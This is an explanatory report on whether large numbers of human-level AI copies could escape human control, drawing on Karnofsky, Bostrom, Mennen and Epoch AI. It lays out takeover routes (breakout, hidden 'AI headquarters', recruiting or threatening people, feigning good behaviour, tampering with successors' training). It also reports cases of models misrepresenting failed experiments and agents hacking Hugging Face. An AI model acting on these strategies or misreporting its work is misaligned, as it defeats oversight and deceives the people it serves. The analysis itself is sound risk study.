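# Could human-level AI escape human control without an intelligence explosion?

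## The question and the terms it depends on

Human-level AI is a system that can do roughly any intellectual task a skilled person could do working remotely from a computer, and do it about as well. Many warnings about losing control of AI concern systems far beyond this level, produced by an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI builds ever more capable AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described such a loop in 1965, and in some later versions the process takes weeks or even hours.

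Some people argue that even without an intelligence explosion, AI no more capable than a skilled person could become uncontrollable, because people can copy it in very large numbers. Holden Karnofsky made the best-known case for this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes.

Whether he is right matters a great deal, because AI progress might stall near human level for lack of data, chips or money. If only vastly superhuman AI can escape control, such a stall would remove or at least postpone the danger. But if large numbers of human-level systems are enough, the danger would remain, since the number of running copies could keep growing even after individual systems stopped improving. A ban on self-improving AI would then address only part of the problem, and safety tests on a single copy would miss any danger that comes from the number of copies.

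The question is whether people could keep control if some AI systems tried to resist them. Whether AI systems would ever try is a separate dispute, which this report sets aside, as Karnofsky does in his essay.

### How a model is made and run

The systems in question are mostly large language models and agents. A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a model that people have given tools, such as a web browser, and set to work on a goal over many steps. Developers create a model by training it, which means running it on enormous amounts of material and adjusting billions of numbers inside it, a little at a time, until its outputs score well. The resulting numbers are the model's weights. They are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model.

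A copy is one running instance of a trained model. Many copies can run at once from the same file of weights. They start with identical skills and diverge only in the instructions, documents and conversations that each one receives. A company needs only spare chips to add another copy, whereas a human engineer takes two decades to raise and educate.

Models read and write in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word, and developers charge by the token. Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026, costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million tokens written, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That makes about 750,000 words of output cost $40, though a model that reasons at length before it answers uses many tokens on the reasoning.

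Training compute is the computation used to create a model, and inference compute is the computation used to run it afterwards. Engineers measure both in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and measure a machine's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Large stocks of hardware are easier to count in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Training a leading model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. Karnofsky compares this to Windows, which cost Microsoft far more to develop than it costs to run on one computer. The argument from numbers rests on this difference, because whoever had enough machines to train a model has enough to run a great many copies of it once training ends.

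The number of copies is a poor guide to how much work they do. A copy may work faster than a person and never sleep, but it may also need five attempts at something a person gets right the first time. A better unit is the human-equivalent worker, which is the amount of running AI that does as much work in a day as one person, on tasks the AI can do. The restriction to those tasks complicates the measure, because they are an odd mix.

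### What "human-level" means

Some definitions of human-level AI are stricter than others. Karnofsky means a system that can do anything a person working remotely could do. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, sets a lower bar for the near-synonym "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which he says need only match most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged the new Claude to be "almost" there by that measure. The difference between "anything" and "most" matters because AI abilities have improved very unevenly.

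AI is furthest ahead of people in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed that had gone unproved since 1859. *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker* (Linford, 2026) reports that a draft of the proof in ordinary prose ran past 250,000 pages. A version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, settled the matter. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten that version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #196*).

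In the same month, the research group Epoch AI published a test of much more ordinary work, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Hong gave six models tasks that Epoch's staff do and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch applies to its employees. No model met the standard on any task. The six included Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

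An earlier round in October shows in more detail where models fall short (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Its 11 tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. The best models scored 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns against reading this as two thirds of the way to automation, since the models may have earned their points on the easier items. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but produced a chart too crowded to read. Both models did well when the task was clearly defined but badly when it called for judgement.

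Epoch drops tasks that models have mastered, so its headline result will tend to show models failing at the tasks that remain. For example, Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Epoch is also a single small employer with exacting tastes. But a broader measure, the Remote Labor Index, gives a similar result. It consists of real freelance projects, and a model passes when graders judge its work at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 passed on 15.8% of the projects, a steep rise from the 4.17% of Opus 4.6, an earlier Claude model, but still failed on about five out of six.

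AI models lack some abilities that any new employee has, such as getting better at a job by doing it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) described a test in which models played a complicated board game repeatedly and showed little evidence of learning from experience.

People who look at different parts of this record reach opposite verdicts. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its co-founder Greg Brockman said that AGI had arrived, according to Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers. The same model then failed all of Epoch's October tasks. One of the four largest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, is how far success on clean, well-specified problems carries over to messy work.

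Under the stricter definition, human-level AI does not yet exist, whatever AI's results in mathematics suggest. When it does arrive, it will not resemble a person, because its strongest skills will have been far above human level for years by the time its weakest skills reach that level. "Human-level" is therefore best read as a minimum for all of a system's abilities. It also helps to ask which skills each step of a supposed escape needs, since a model that is excellent at finding security holes may be very bad at running a covert organisation for six months.

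### Faster, more numerous, better

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, separated three ways in which a mind could exceed a human one in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The chapter summary in *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group, gives them as follows:

- A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind does, only much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing thinking system across many general fields.
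- A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all, in the way that people can do things other animals cannot.

Customers can already pay for faster AI and for more agents. In 2025 OpenAI's researchers compared models with professionals on GDPval, a set of realistic work tasks, and found the models roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper (Import AI 2025). This somewhat overstates the models' advantage, because someone still has to check and correct their work. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's customers can pay double to have Fable 5.2 run 2.5 times faster. Epoch AI estimates that up to nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models (Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

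Making an AI faster has different effects from running more copies of it. Suppose a job takes one person 100 working days, of which 90 days' work can be divided among people working at the same time and 10 days' work must be done in strict order. A million copies at human speed would need slightly more than 10 days, and adding another million would save almost no time. A single copy at 100 times human speed would finish in one day. *Superintelligence 5* makes the general point that a collective has to split its task into parallel parts, needs more communication between them, and never produces a single item as quickly as one fast mind could. A group does have the advantage that its members know different things and approach problems differently, though copies made from the same weights would differ less than people do.

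Proponents of the argument from numbers assume, for the sake of argument, that AI is fast and numerous but doesn't think better than humans do. They want to show that the danger does not depend on minds beyond our comprehension. The assumption about quality is already a strained description of real systems, given what happened to the Riemann hypothesis. Bostrom thinks each kind of superintelligence could eventually bring about the others, because a fast or very numerous population could do the research that leads to better minds. A world with billions of human-level copies and no improvement in their quality may therefore not last long.

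One question of definition is whether a million coordinated human-level copies still count as human-level. The essay *The IABIED statement is not literally true* addresses this question while disputing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predict that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The essay imagines billions of copies of an AI about as clever and cooperative as the writer's ablest friends, all running at 100 times human speed. It argues that although each copy is only human-level, together they would soon surpass humanity in economic, scientific and military matters, and so would meet the book's definition of a superintelligence. It dismisses as a quibble the reply that a collective is not a single mind, since developers already run many instances in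 parallel on one problem. The essay uses this example to argue that such a superintelligence might be safe, because people could study one harmless copy before running billions. A commenter objected that a civilisation of human-level systems differs from a single system in many ways, and that much could go wrong at the larger scale that testing one copy would not reveal.

Much depends on his figures. A million copies at human speed amount to the workforce of a very large company. Nobody regards such companies as superintelligent, and they are often slower to respond than the people in them. At 100 times human speed, the same copies could work as many hours as 100 million people, more than any employer has ever had. Bostrom's term "collective superintelligence" then begins to fit, provided that the copies work together well, which is a large assumption. A commenter on the reading-group post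 estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries first. On either explanation, breakthroughs did not increase in proportion to the number of scientists.

It makes sense to apply "human-level" to a single copy of an AI and leave open what a population of copies amounts to. Critics can then fairly say that the argument from the number of copies brings back superintelligence in a collective form. This form would still be distinctive because it would require buying more chips rather than discovering how to build a better mind.

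### Three degrees of lost control

People use "escape control" to describe outcomes that differ widely in severity, and much of the disagreement about whether AI could do it comes from failing to distinguish them.

The mildest form of escape is breakout, in which some copies of an AI act outside the supervision of the people responsible for them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Breakout has already happened in at least a limited form. 80,000 Hours mentions a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A breakout may last only minutes before somebody notices and stops the program.

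Persistence, the second and harder step, means that people cannot find the stray copies and shut them down without sacrificing more than they are willing to. An AI system might persist through autonomous replication, setting up working copies of itself on other machines without human help. In Karnofsky's example, AIs instead recruit human allies, who rent servers and buy property for them. The resulting hidden "AI headquarters" belongs on paper to ordinary human owners, so the authorities have little reason to look at it. Persistence also depends partly on politics, because governments could stop nearly every copy on Earth by cutting the power to every data centre, but would be very slow to do so in an economy that ran on those machines.

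Overpowering, the gravest outcome, means that AIs can impose their aims on humanity despite organised resistance. Karnofsky calls this "defeat" and describes it as people being "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". In one of his examples, AIs infiltrate computer systems so thoroughly that they can disable or control most of the world's other equipment. Bostrom calls superiority large enough to achieve complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage".

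The three need not happen in order. Stray copies might survive for decades as a criminal nuisance, like a botnet that police never fully eradicate, without coming close to overpowering anyone. AIs might also overpower people without breaking out first. Karnofsky thinks the most likely course is that companies and armies themselves put AIs in charge of much of the economy and many weapons, while the AIs behave well and wait for an opportunity.

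An argument can therefore succeed for one degree and fail for another. The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that agents can get past a security barrier, but almost no evidence that they could hold territory against an army. A huge number of copies in corporate data centres matters for overpowering only if those copies would act together, and it matters little for breakout, which a single copy can manage. The degrees also require different skills. Breakout mainly requires hacking, which is the kind of clearly defined task that current models excel at. Persistence requires months of improvised work with money, suppliers and human accomplices, which is much closer to the work that Epoch's models failed at.

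## The argument that human-level skill and large numbers are enough

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that AIs could defeat humanity through numbers and resources, without the "cognitive superpowers" in Bostrom's standard case for taking the danger seriously. Bostrom imagined an AI that could design its own successor, hack software across the world, manipulate people, and invent weapons that were quick to build and powerful enough to overpower armies. His case gave little reason to worry to anyone who doubted that a mind could do such things. Karnofsky wrote for readers who accepted that people might misuse AI but found the idea of AI itself going to war with humanity comical. He calls his point unoriginal, and the researcher Kaj Sotala had earlier argued that an AI could cause a catastrophe without first becoming vastly superior to people.

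In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), an interview, Karnofsky went further, saying that one could make the entire case for extreme concern while assuming that AI never becomes smarter than a human. Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, regretted that people raising the alarm, including himself, had talked so much more about superintelligence than about the number of AIs, because many listeners lose interest as soon as they hear of superhuman minds.

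### The five premises

Karnofsky does not number his steps, but his argument comes to five premises.

1. Running a trained model costs far less than training it. This threatens nobody by itself, but it is what makes large numbers affordable.
2. Whoever trains the first human-level AI can therefore run a huge population of copies, several hundred million of them for a year by his estimate. The size of the population matters for overpowering, not for breakout.
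3. The copies can coordinate against people. Overpowering depends on this almost entirely, whereas a handful of copies could persist in hiding without help from the rest.
4. Some copies can find a place where people cannot shut them down. This is persistence, and it requires a breakout first, because copies under full supervision could not prepare such a place.
5. From there, they can gather enough money, hardware, weapons and human helpers to defeat everyone else. This is overpowering.

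The starting population would also grow. AIs that do skilled work can earn money, which they or their owners can use to rent more computers. The AIs can also research how to run AI more efficiently, so that the same chips support more copies. Karnofsky thinks this could quickly increase the population to billions and create a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one.

The research on efficiency brings something close to an intelligence explosion back into the argument. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that if AIs find a way to make AI twice as efficient, the same hardware can run twice as many AIs, which may then find the next doubling sooner. This loop resembles the one Good described, but it produces more workers instead of smarter ones. In the same interview, Karnofsky called explosive growth "a really key premise" of his views on AI risk and granted that without rapid change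 the future would be "a lot less scary". If the number of copies grew only as fast as factories could make chips, people might have years to notice trouble and adapt. His argument therefore doesn't require superhuman minds, but it is much less urgent without fast growth of some kind.

### The assumption that AIs would try

Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people consistently build AIs that coordinate with each other to try to overthrow humanity. He leaves the argument for this to a sequel, *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, where he starts from the fact that developers train AI by trial and error and reward the answers that human judges like. Because judges are sometimes wrong, an AI that has learned to give the answers they will believe scores better than one that has learned to tell the truth. Karnofsky expects this training to produce systems with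 aims that nobody chose, and he points out that avoiding shutdown and controlling the world would help with almost any ambitious aim. He assumes throughout the sequel that developers take no specific measures against the problem.

He gives several reasons for examining whether AIs could win before asking whether they would try. People do not usually keep things around that could end civilisation if they "tried". If developers are about to create one, he thinks it is sensible to ask why it would not be dangerous, and the burden of proof falls on those who feel safe. He also argues that such things are very rare, since civilisation has lasted for thousands of years despite natural disasters and has come through two world wars without seeming close to collapse. He is frightened by something that can plan and invent as people do, in greater numbers. Finally, he expects people who disagree about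 whether AI could defeat humanity to talk past each other in almost any conversation about AI.

A critic may reply that the same conditional is true of groups that few people fear. If all the world's soldiers decided together to overthrow everyone else, they would probably succeed, but few people worry about this because soldiers have families among the civilians, serve rival countries, and have no common cause. Knowing that a group could win if it tried shows how much we are trusting it, but gives us very little evidence about whether it will betray us. The natural answer is that people understand soldiers far better than they understand AI. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that developers have little insight into whether their systems have goals or what those goals would be. This answer is fair, but it makes the worry depend on our ignorance of AI's motives, and Karnofsky had set the question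 of motives aside.

Motives and abilities are also difficult to separate, because what an AI wants affects how much risk it would accept, which other AIs would join it, and whether it would fight at all. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, likewise assumes that AIs will seek and gain substantial power, and asks whether people would lose theirs as a result. In his account, this could happen if AIs exercised illegitimate power over people, took away their ability to build decent lives, or left humanity with no influence over the direction of civilisation. He concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AIs to have extremely strong forms of power, and he considers the case for expecting such power speculative.

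One reason for his caution is that an AI might get more human labour, at less risk, by paying for it than by using force, which would invite retaliation from people and from any AIs they still controlled. Countries sometimes go to war for what they want from their neighbours, but they often do better by buying it, since war is expensive and uncertain even for the stronger side. Some goals would also give an AI no reason to seek control of civilisation. Bales gives the example of a system whose only goal is to advise, within the next minute, on a single share trade. Karnofsky therefore has to assume that the AIs are hostile and also that they have ambitious aims that fit well together but would be poorly served by any compromise with people.

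Bales also describes a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, in which AIs have the strongest incentive to control people. Very weak AIs could not gain power over people, while very strong ones might not bother to subdue them, having little to fear from them and little use for their labour (though they could still do great harm in passing). Human-level AI seems to fall within this zone, which supports Karnofsky's argument, because copies no cleverer than people would have good reason to fear being switched off. But they would also need people to build and repair things for them, which makes trade more attractive. Bales leaves open whether the zone exists, since any system able to dominate people might already be too capable to need them.

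*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could gradually lose control even if no AI ever sought power. In its account, economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed human participation, and that need disappears as AI replaces people in all of them. A reader who finds Karnofsky's assumption absurd has therefore ruled out only one way of losing control. The two arguments need different evidence. A gradual loss doesn't require any copies to escape, hide or fight, so showing that people can catch and stop escaped copies would do little to refute the argument for gradual loss.

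### AI everywhere, or AI held back

Karnofsky describes two cases. In the first, which he considers most likely, people hand AIs much of the economy and many weapons while the AIs wait for their chance. It begins when the company that develops the first human-level AI runs huge numbers of copies to earn money and improve efficiency. Scattered incidents occur as AI spreads, but the world keeps using it. Karnofsky compares the AIs to people on the eve of a revolution who avoid doomed local uprisings and wait until they can rise together.

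By July 2025 Karnofsky was working at Anthropic, and he developed this idea in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He said that the best plan for a hostile AI not yet far beyond human ability would in many ways be to do nothing. It would be as helpful and honest as possible while people gave it more and more responsibility. Safety researchers would then be in an almost impossible position, because they would have no bad behaviour to show anyone.

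Wiblin pointed out that a model that waits may be replaced by a newer one, from the same company or another, which might not share its aims. Karnofsky agreed that this could set a deadline. An AI facing replacement might try to tamper with the training of later models to make them more loyal to it, and he thought people should worry most about opportunities of that kind. The risk of replacement is a serious weakness in the waiting strategy, because developers replace their leading models every few months, whereas AI could take years to spread through industry and the armed forces. An AI that tampers with training is also no longer just waiting, so it risks discovery. Karnofsky added that it would in some ways have to solve the alignment problem, the problem of giving a model the aims one intends, which human researchers have not solved.

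In the other case, people cautiously restrict human-level AI to a tiny share of the world's computers. Carl Shulman, a researcher whom Karnofsky quotes, calls the remaining machines "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI that found enough security holes could make a few copies of itself and recruit a few human allies. It could then earn money and rent more servers until its allies were running a vast number of copies. To an outsider, this might look like a group of people renting computers for financial trading. Karnofsky thinks this world would in many ways be more dangerous than the crowded one, because an escaped AI would face little competition for computing power.

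If AI is already widely used, the AIs may not need to break out until late, because people supply the numbers and much of the access. If AI is scarce, the AIs break out first and grow in number afterwards.

Caution could help more than Karnofsky's cases seem to suggest. Both widespread use and restriction end in danger, but in the restricted case governments limit AI while, oddly, letting anyone rent enormous amounts of computing power without questions. A government determined enough to restrict AI could also keep track of data centres' largest customers, which would put much of that computing power out of an escaped AI's reach. Until it has multiplied, a lone AI also lacks the numbers on which the argument depends. It is one skilled fugitive with no money, and it has to avoid capture using abilities no better than a person's. Unlike a human fugitive, though, it can leave copies behind,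 and if even one survives, that copy can try again.

### The "AI headquarters"

Even AIs that worked in every office would be vulnerable in an open conflict, because most of the servers they ran on would be in a limited number of places. People who recognised the threat could attack those places or shut them down. Karnofsky therefore thinks the AIs would need a headquarters of their own, where they could run servers, make plans and eventually build equipment.

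Besides having human allies own a base on paper, the AIs might threaten political leaders or the heads of AI companies into cooperating. Or they could stay where they are, exploiting weaknesses in a company's security to use its servers for their own purposes while appearing to work for the company. If AIs already operated enough military equipment, they could defend territory or make a deal with a government. Karnofsky expects a real attempt to combine several of these methods.

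A headquarters could pay for its own expansion. It might become dangerous enough that people hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. People might know that the AIs there were seeking independence and behaving badly in some ways without knowing how serious the threat was. The AIs could split up across several sites. When they attacked, AIs elsewhere would join in. People could switch off any they caught, but would then struggle to get much use from their own servers and robots.

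Karnofsky calls all this "necessarily speculative" and offers it as a set of examples. He argues more broadly that people should not count on any particular method of stopping a large, coordinated population of AIs, including shutting down servers. The variety of routes supports this claim, since defenders would have to guard against all of them, but some routes are much safer for the AIs than others. AIs hiding on a company's servers are safe only while the deception lasts, and the company can still turn off the machines. Defended territory is much safer, but AIs that can hold territory against an army are already close to winning. A rented building falls between the two. A building small enough to escape notice will probably hold few chips at first, and one large enough to change the balance of power will use a lot of electricity that somebody supplies and bills for.

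In 2022, Karnofsky included biological weapons among his examples of what AIs might develop at a headquarters, but he later told 80,000 Hours that they were one of the worst strategies for an early hostile AI. He argued that an attack wouldn't bring the AI closer to ruling the world, and would make people angry, alert and much less willing to trust AI with anything. He thought such an AI would do better to focus on influencing other AIs, or on getting a safe headquarters of its own, mainly to make deals with them.

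### Skilled people on another planet

Karnofsky asks us to imagine a huge and rapidly growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the Internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and therefore about a large population of AIs without bodies.

This argument is a good answer to the objection that software cannot hurt anyone. Criminals already rob people they have never met, and companies hire contractors they know only online. A hundred million hostile people who could operate this way would be a grave problem even if none of them were geniuses. Comparing AIs to people also makes the danger easier to judge, because everyone has some idea of what skilled humans can do, while the abilities of a superintelligence are unknown.

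But the attackers in Karnofsky's comparison have their own planet, with its own power stations and factories, and nobody on Earth can switch them off. AIs would start out running on chips that people own, in buildings that people can enter, using electricity that people supply. To gain the independence that the attackers have from the start, they would have to set up a headquarters, which is perhaps the hardest part of the whole plan. The attackers also share a home and a cause, whereas copies of an AI work for rival owners under different instructions.

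People on Earth could not study the attackers closely either. But an AI developer can record what its models write, test the same model with thousands of staged opportunities to misbehave, and retrain it if the results are bad. In practice, the records are incomplete. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that many customers use AI under agreements to delete every interaction, so investigators might be unable to tell that an AI had caused a disaster.

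In other respects the comparison makes AIs look weaker than they would be. Earth could cut its connection to the other planet without losing anything it relied on. If AI were everywhere, the AIs would already have passwords, write the software and do much of the work, and cutting them off would mean doing without all of that. A closer comparison might be a country that depends on a huge number of foreign contractors who live in housing owned by their employers. The contractors could do great damage from the inside. Their employers could evict them any day, but the longer the arrangement lasted, the more disruptive an eviction would be.

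### Which premises carry the weight

Karnofsky briefly replies to three common objections. AIs without bodies could recruit people, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and make money through research and trading. A balance of power between the many companies and governments that have AI would not help if the AIs had different goals from people and were willing to coordinate against them. Some warning signs would probably appear, but in civil wars and revolutions people go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to succeed together.

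The claims about cost and numbers are the best supported of the five premises, because they follow from how developers make and run models today, but they are also the least decisive. Several hundred million copies that do not act together are a very large workforce, and many of them would be available to help people against the rest. Coordination matters far more to the argument, yet Karnofsky includes it in his opening assumption and says little about how it would work, beyond suggesting in a footnote that AIs could open email accounts and write to each other. He has since treated it as a real difficulty. In 2023 he told Wiblin and Harris that near-human AIs might coordinate badly and end up cooperating with people a good deal, and in 2025 he guessed that coordination, for instance between AIs at different companies, would account for many of the obstacles to a takeover.

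Safety from shutdown matters about as much as unity. Without it, even a perfectly united population of AIs would survive only until people decided to turn it off. If the AIs were both united and safe from shutdown, they could much more plausibly gather the resources to win, since they would resemble a hostile country with an enormous skilled workforce. Karnofsky no longer seems to regard an AI victory as settled for AI near the human level. He told 80,000 Hours that people might be able to make takeover very hard or "basically impossible" at that stage, and use the time to get useful work out of the AIs before more capable ones arrive.

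## Whether AI would stay at human level

An obvious objection to Karnofsky's argument is that several hundred million copies able to do any remote job could also do AI research. Somewhere between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of people produce today's progress in AI. A developer who assigned one copy in a thousand to the same work would have several hundred thousand researchers. They would soon build AI better than themselves, and their successors would do the same, so AI would stay at human level only very briefly.

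If this objection were right and AI soon passed human level, people would be no safer, because they would face the far more capable systems of Bostrom's standard case. But Karnofsky's argument would be much less useful in practice. There is less point in preparing for a population of human-level AIs that lasts only a few months, unless some of them escape in that time.

One of forecasters' main disagreements is about how long AI would stay at human level. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argues in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) that many people now expect human-level AI very soon but don't worry much about extinction because they expect it to transform the world slowly. In a slow transition, huge numbers of human-level AI copies would be around for years, so these people have more reason than most to ask whether the number of copies alone would be dangerous.

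### Which ability AI gains first

Alex Mennen's post on the forum LessWrong, *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion* (2017), compares two thresholds. An AI starts an intelligence explosion once it is sufficiently better than human researchers at building AI. It gains a decisive strategic advantage once it is sufficiently better than humanity at shaping the world to its own ends. If AI reaches the research threshold first, it starts an intelligence explosion and gains a decisive advantage soon afterwards. If it reaches the other threshold first, people could lose control to a system that had never improved itself.

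Most writers assumed that an intelligence explosion would come before an AI takeover, and Mennen wanted only to show that the reverse was plausible. Some tasks are much easier for AI than for people and others are much harder, and in 2017 AI could not program other AI well. He saw no strong reason to think AI would find it harder to take over the world than to start an explosion. A system moderately better than people might find a vulnerability that no human would think of. Or it might be so good at some other kind of engineering that it could build machines to out-compete us, if it could get the materials.

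Evidence since then has mostly gone against this ordering. Building AI involves a lot of coding and many experiments with measurable results, which suits current models well. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic says Claude writes over 90% of the company's code. Gaining power involves a lot of long, messy work with money and people, which models still do badly, although hacking is an important exception. Running many copies of an AI would not settle which comes first, because extra copies would help with both research and gaining power. They may help research less than expected, since AI experiments need the same chips that the AI researchers run on.

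Mennen also suggested that an AI might decline to build a better one if it could not give its successor its own preferences, because it would be creating a rival. He thought this unlikely to stop an AI with an explicit description of its preferences, but current models have no such description. Whatever aims they have are spread through billions of numbers, so they would face the same alignment problem as human developers.

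This argument applies better to an escaped AI than to one working for a company. To avoid building a successor, a company's AI would have to refuse instructions or secretly do the research badly, and its developers could then retrain it or give the work to another model. Its resistance would also achieve little if other developers went on building successors. But an AI that fears its successors could gain power more safely by running more copies of itself, because copies from the same weights start out with the same aims. An AI that could not solve the alignment problem would therefore have good reason to run more copies instead of building a more capable successor, and Karnofsky's argument depends on this.

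Mennen concluded that AI would be easier to contain without an intelligence explosion. AIs that tried to seize power would have a smaller lead over people and would be more likely to fail, and people would be more likely to see the danger coming. He considered attempts to contain an AI after an explosion "pretty much hopeless". He suggested that early safety work might concentrate on explosions, because people could deal with the slower risks nearer the time.

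These reassurances are about the ability of individual systems. The number of AIs can grow quickly even if none of them improves, so people might predict exactly what each copy could do and still be surprised by how many there were. After a commenter raised the point, Mennen added that a slow route would probably end with many AIs that had an advantage over people but not necessarily over each other. The commenter expected companies to sell human-level AIs around the world for many purposes, and thought people using brain–computer interfaces might keep up with them for a while.

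### Five ways progress could stall

The human-level stage would last longer if something held up further progress. This could happen in at least five ways:

- AI could reach a plateau, either because current methods stop working or because of some deeper limit on machine intelligence.
- Governments could pause the development of more capable systems, perhaps through an international agreement.
- The supply of chips could collapse, for example because of a war between China and Taiwan, and take years to recover.
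- AI companies could abstain from going further, under commitments to stop if a model becomes dangerous before safeguards are ready.
- Production times could become very long, if each new model needs months of computation and hundreds of billions of dollars.

Some causes of a slowdown are especially likely near human level. Politicians who ignored weaker systems would find it hard to ignore one that could do their staff's work. AI could also plateau at a level where it can do 90 to 95% of intellectual work but not the frontier science needed to improve itself. AI's results in mathematics make a simple version of this idea hard to believe. A narrower version, in which models solve well-defined problems but choose poorly among research questions, fits Epoch's tests rather well.

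The number of AI copies would depend heavily on why progress stalled. A collapse in chip supply would limit both the number of copies and their quality, while long production times would only delay the next model. After a plateau, companies could keep buying chips and running more copies. A pause on training, whether governments imposed it or companies chose it, would free the training chips to run even more. A policy of stopping at human level, often presented as the cautious one, would therefore create the situation Karnofsky describes unless it also limited how many copies people could run.

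AI progress shows little sign of a plateau so far. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of ability, which it attributed to reasoning models. A pause has more support than it used to. According to The Decoder, Anthropic favours giving the world a way to slow or briefly halt work on the most capable models, in a form that others could verify, though this is still far from an agreement to use it.

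### Doubts about the explosion

Even if nothing stopped progress, AI might improve too slowly to cause an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Thorstad makes this case in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). The hypothesis is that machine intelligence will undergo sustained, accelerating growth until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks claims this strong need extraordinary evidence, because fast growth often levels off. He cites a 1960 model that projected an infinite human population by 2026.

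He also argues that good ideas become harder to find once people have found the easy ones. Chipmakers kept improving their products at a steady pace between 1971 and 2014, but only by spending far more on research, whose productivity fell eighteen-fold. AI researchers would face the same difficulty. Bottlenecks are another problem. If a process has ten equal parts and researchers speed up nine of them without limit, the whole process becomes only ten times faster.

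Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, accept that ideas get harder to find but think that AI could overcome this, even with a fixed stock of chips. A simplified version of their model shows how. Let R be all the research done so far and S the efficiency of AI software. If each doubling of R brings r doublings of S, then S is proportional to R^r. Once AI does the research, more efficient software means more researchers on the same chips, so R grows at a rate proportional to S:

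dR/dt ∝ R^r

When r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, which leads to an intelligence explosion. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When r is less than 1, AI keeps improving but each doubling takes longer. Eth and Davidson compared the pace of software progress with the growth in the number of researchers, and concluded that r is probably above 1.

That estimate is shaky, because human researchers have had rapidly growing amounts of computing power for experiments, and some of the progress credited to them may be due to the extra chips. Eth and Davidson think that limited computing power for experiments and the months it takes to train each new model would slow an explosion but might not prevent it, because more efficient software also reduces the computing power that experiments and training need.

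Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not prevent research from taking AI "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His argument therefore does not rule out AI somewhat better than the best human experts, but it makes a long period without vastly superhuman AI more likely. Although Thorstad wants to calm fears about AI, readers who agree with him have more reason to consider the danger from large numbers of human-level AIs, since he removes the main ground for thinking that AI would stay at human level only briefly.

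### How much AI research AI does now

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. The share was 1% in March, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work but did not operate fully autonomously in any part of it. Anthropic used ratings from its own models to make the estimate, which is a reason for caution.

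A 26% share of the work need not speed up research much. If that share took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Any larger gain would have to come from Claude's help with work led by people.

According to KSL, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. That is comparable to the number of people behind AI progress worldwide, yet people still led most of the company's research. So far, large numbers of agents that are each less capable than a human researcher have not been enough to start an intelligence explosion.

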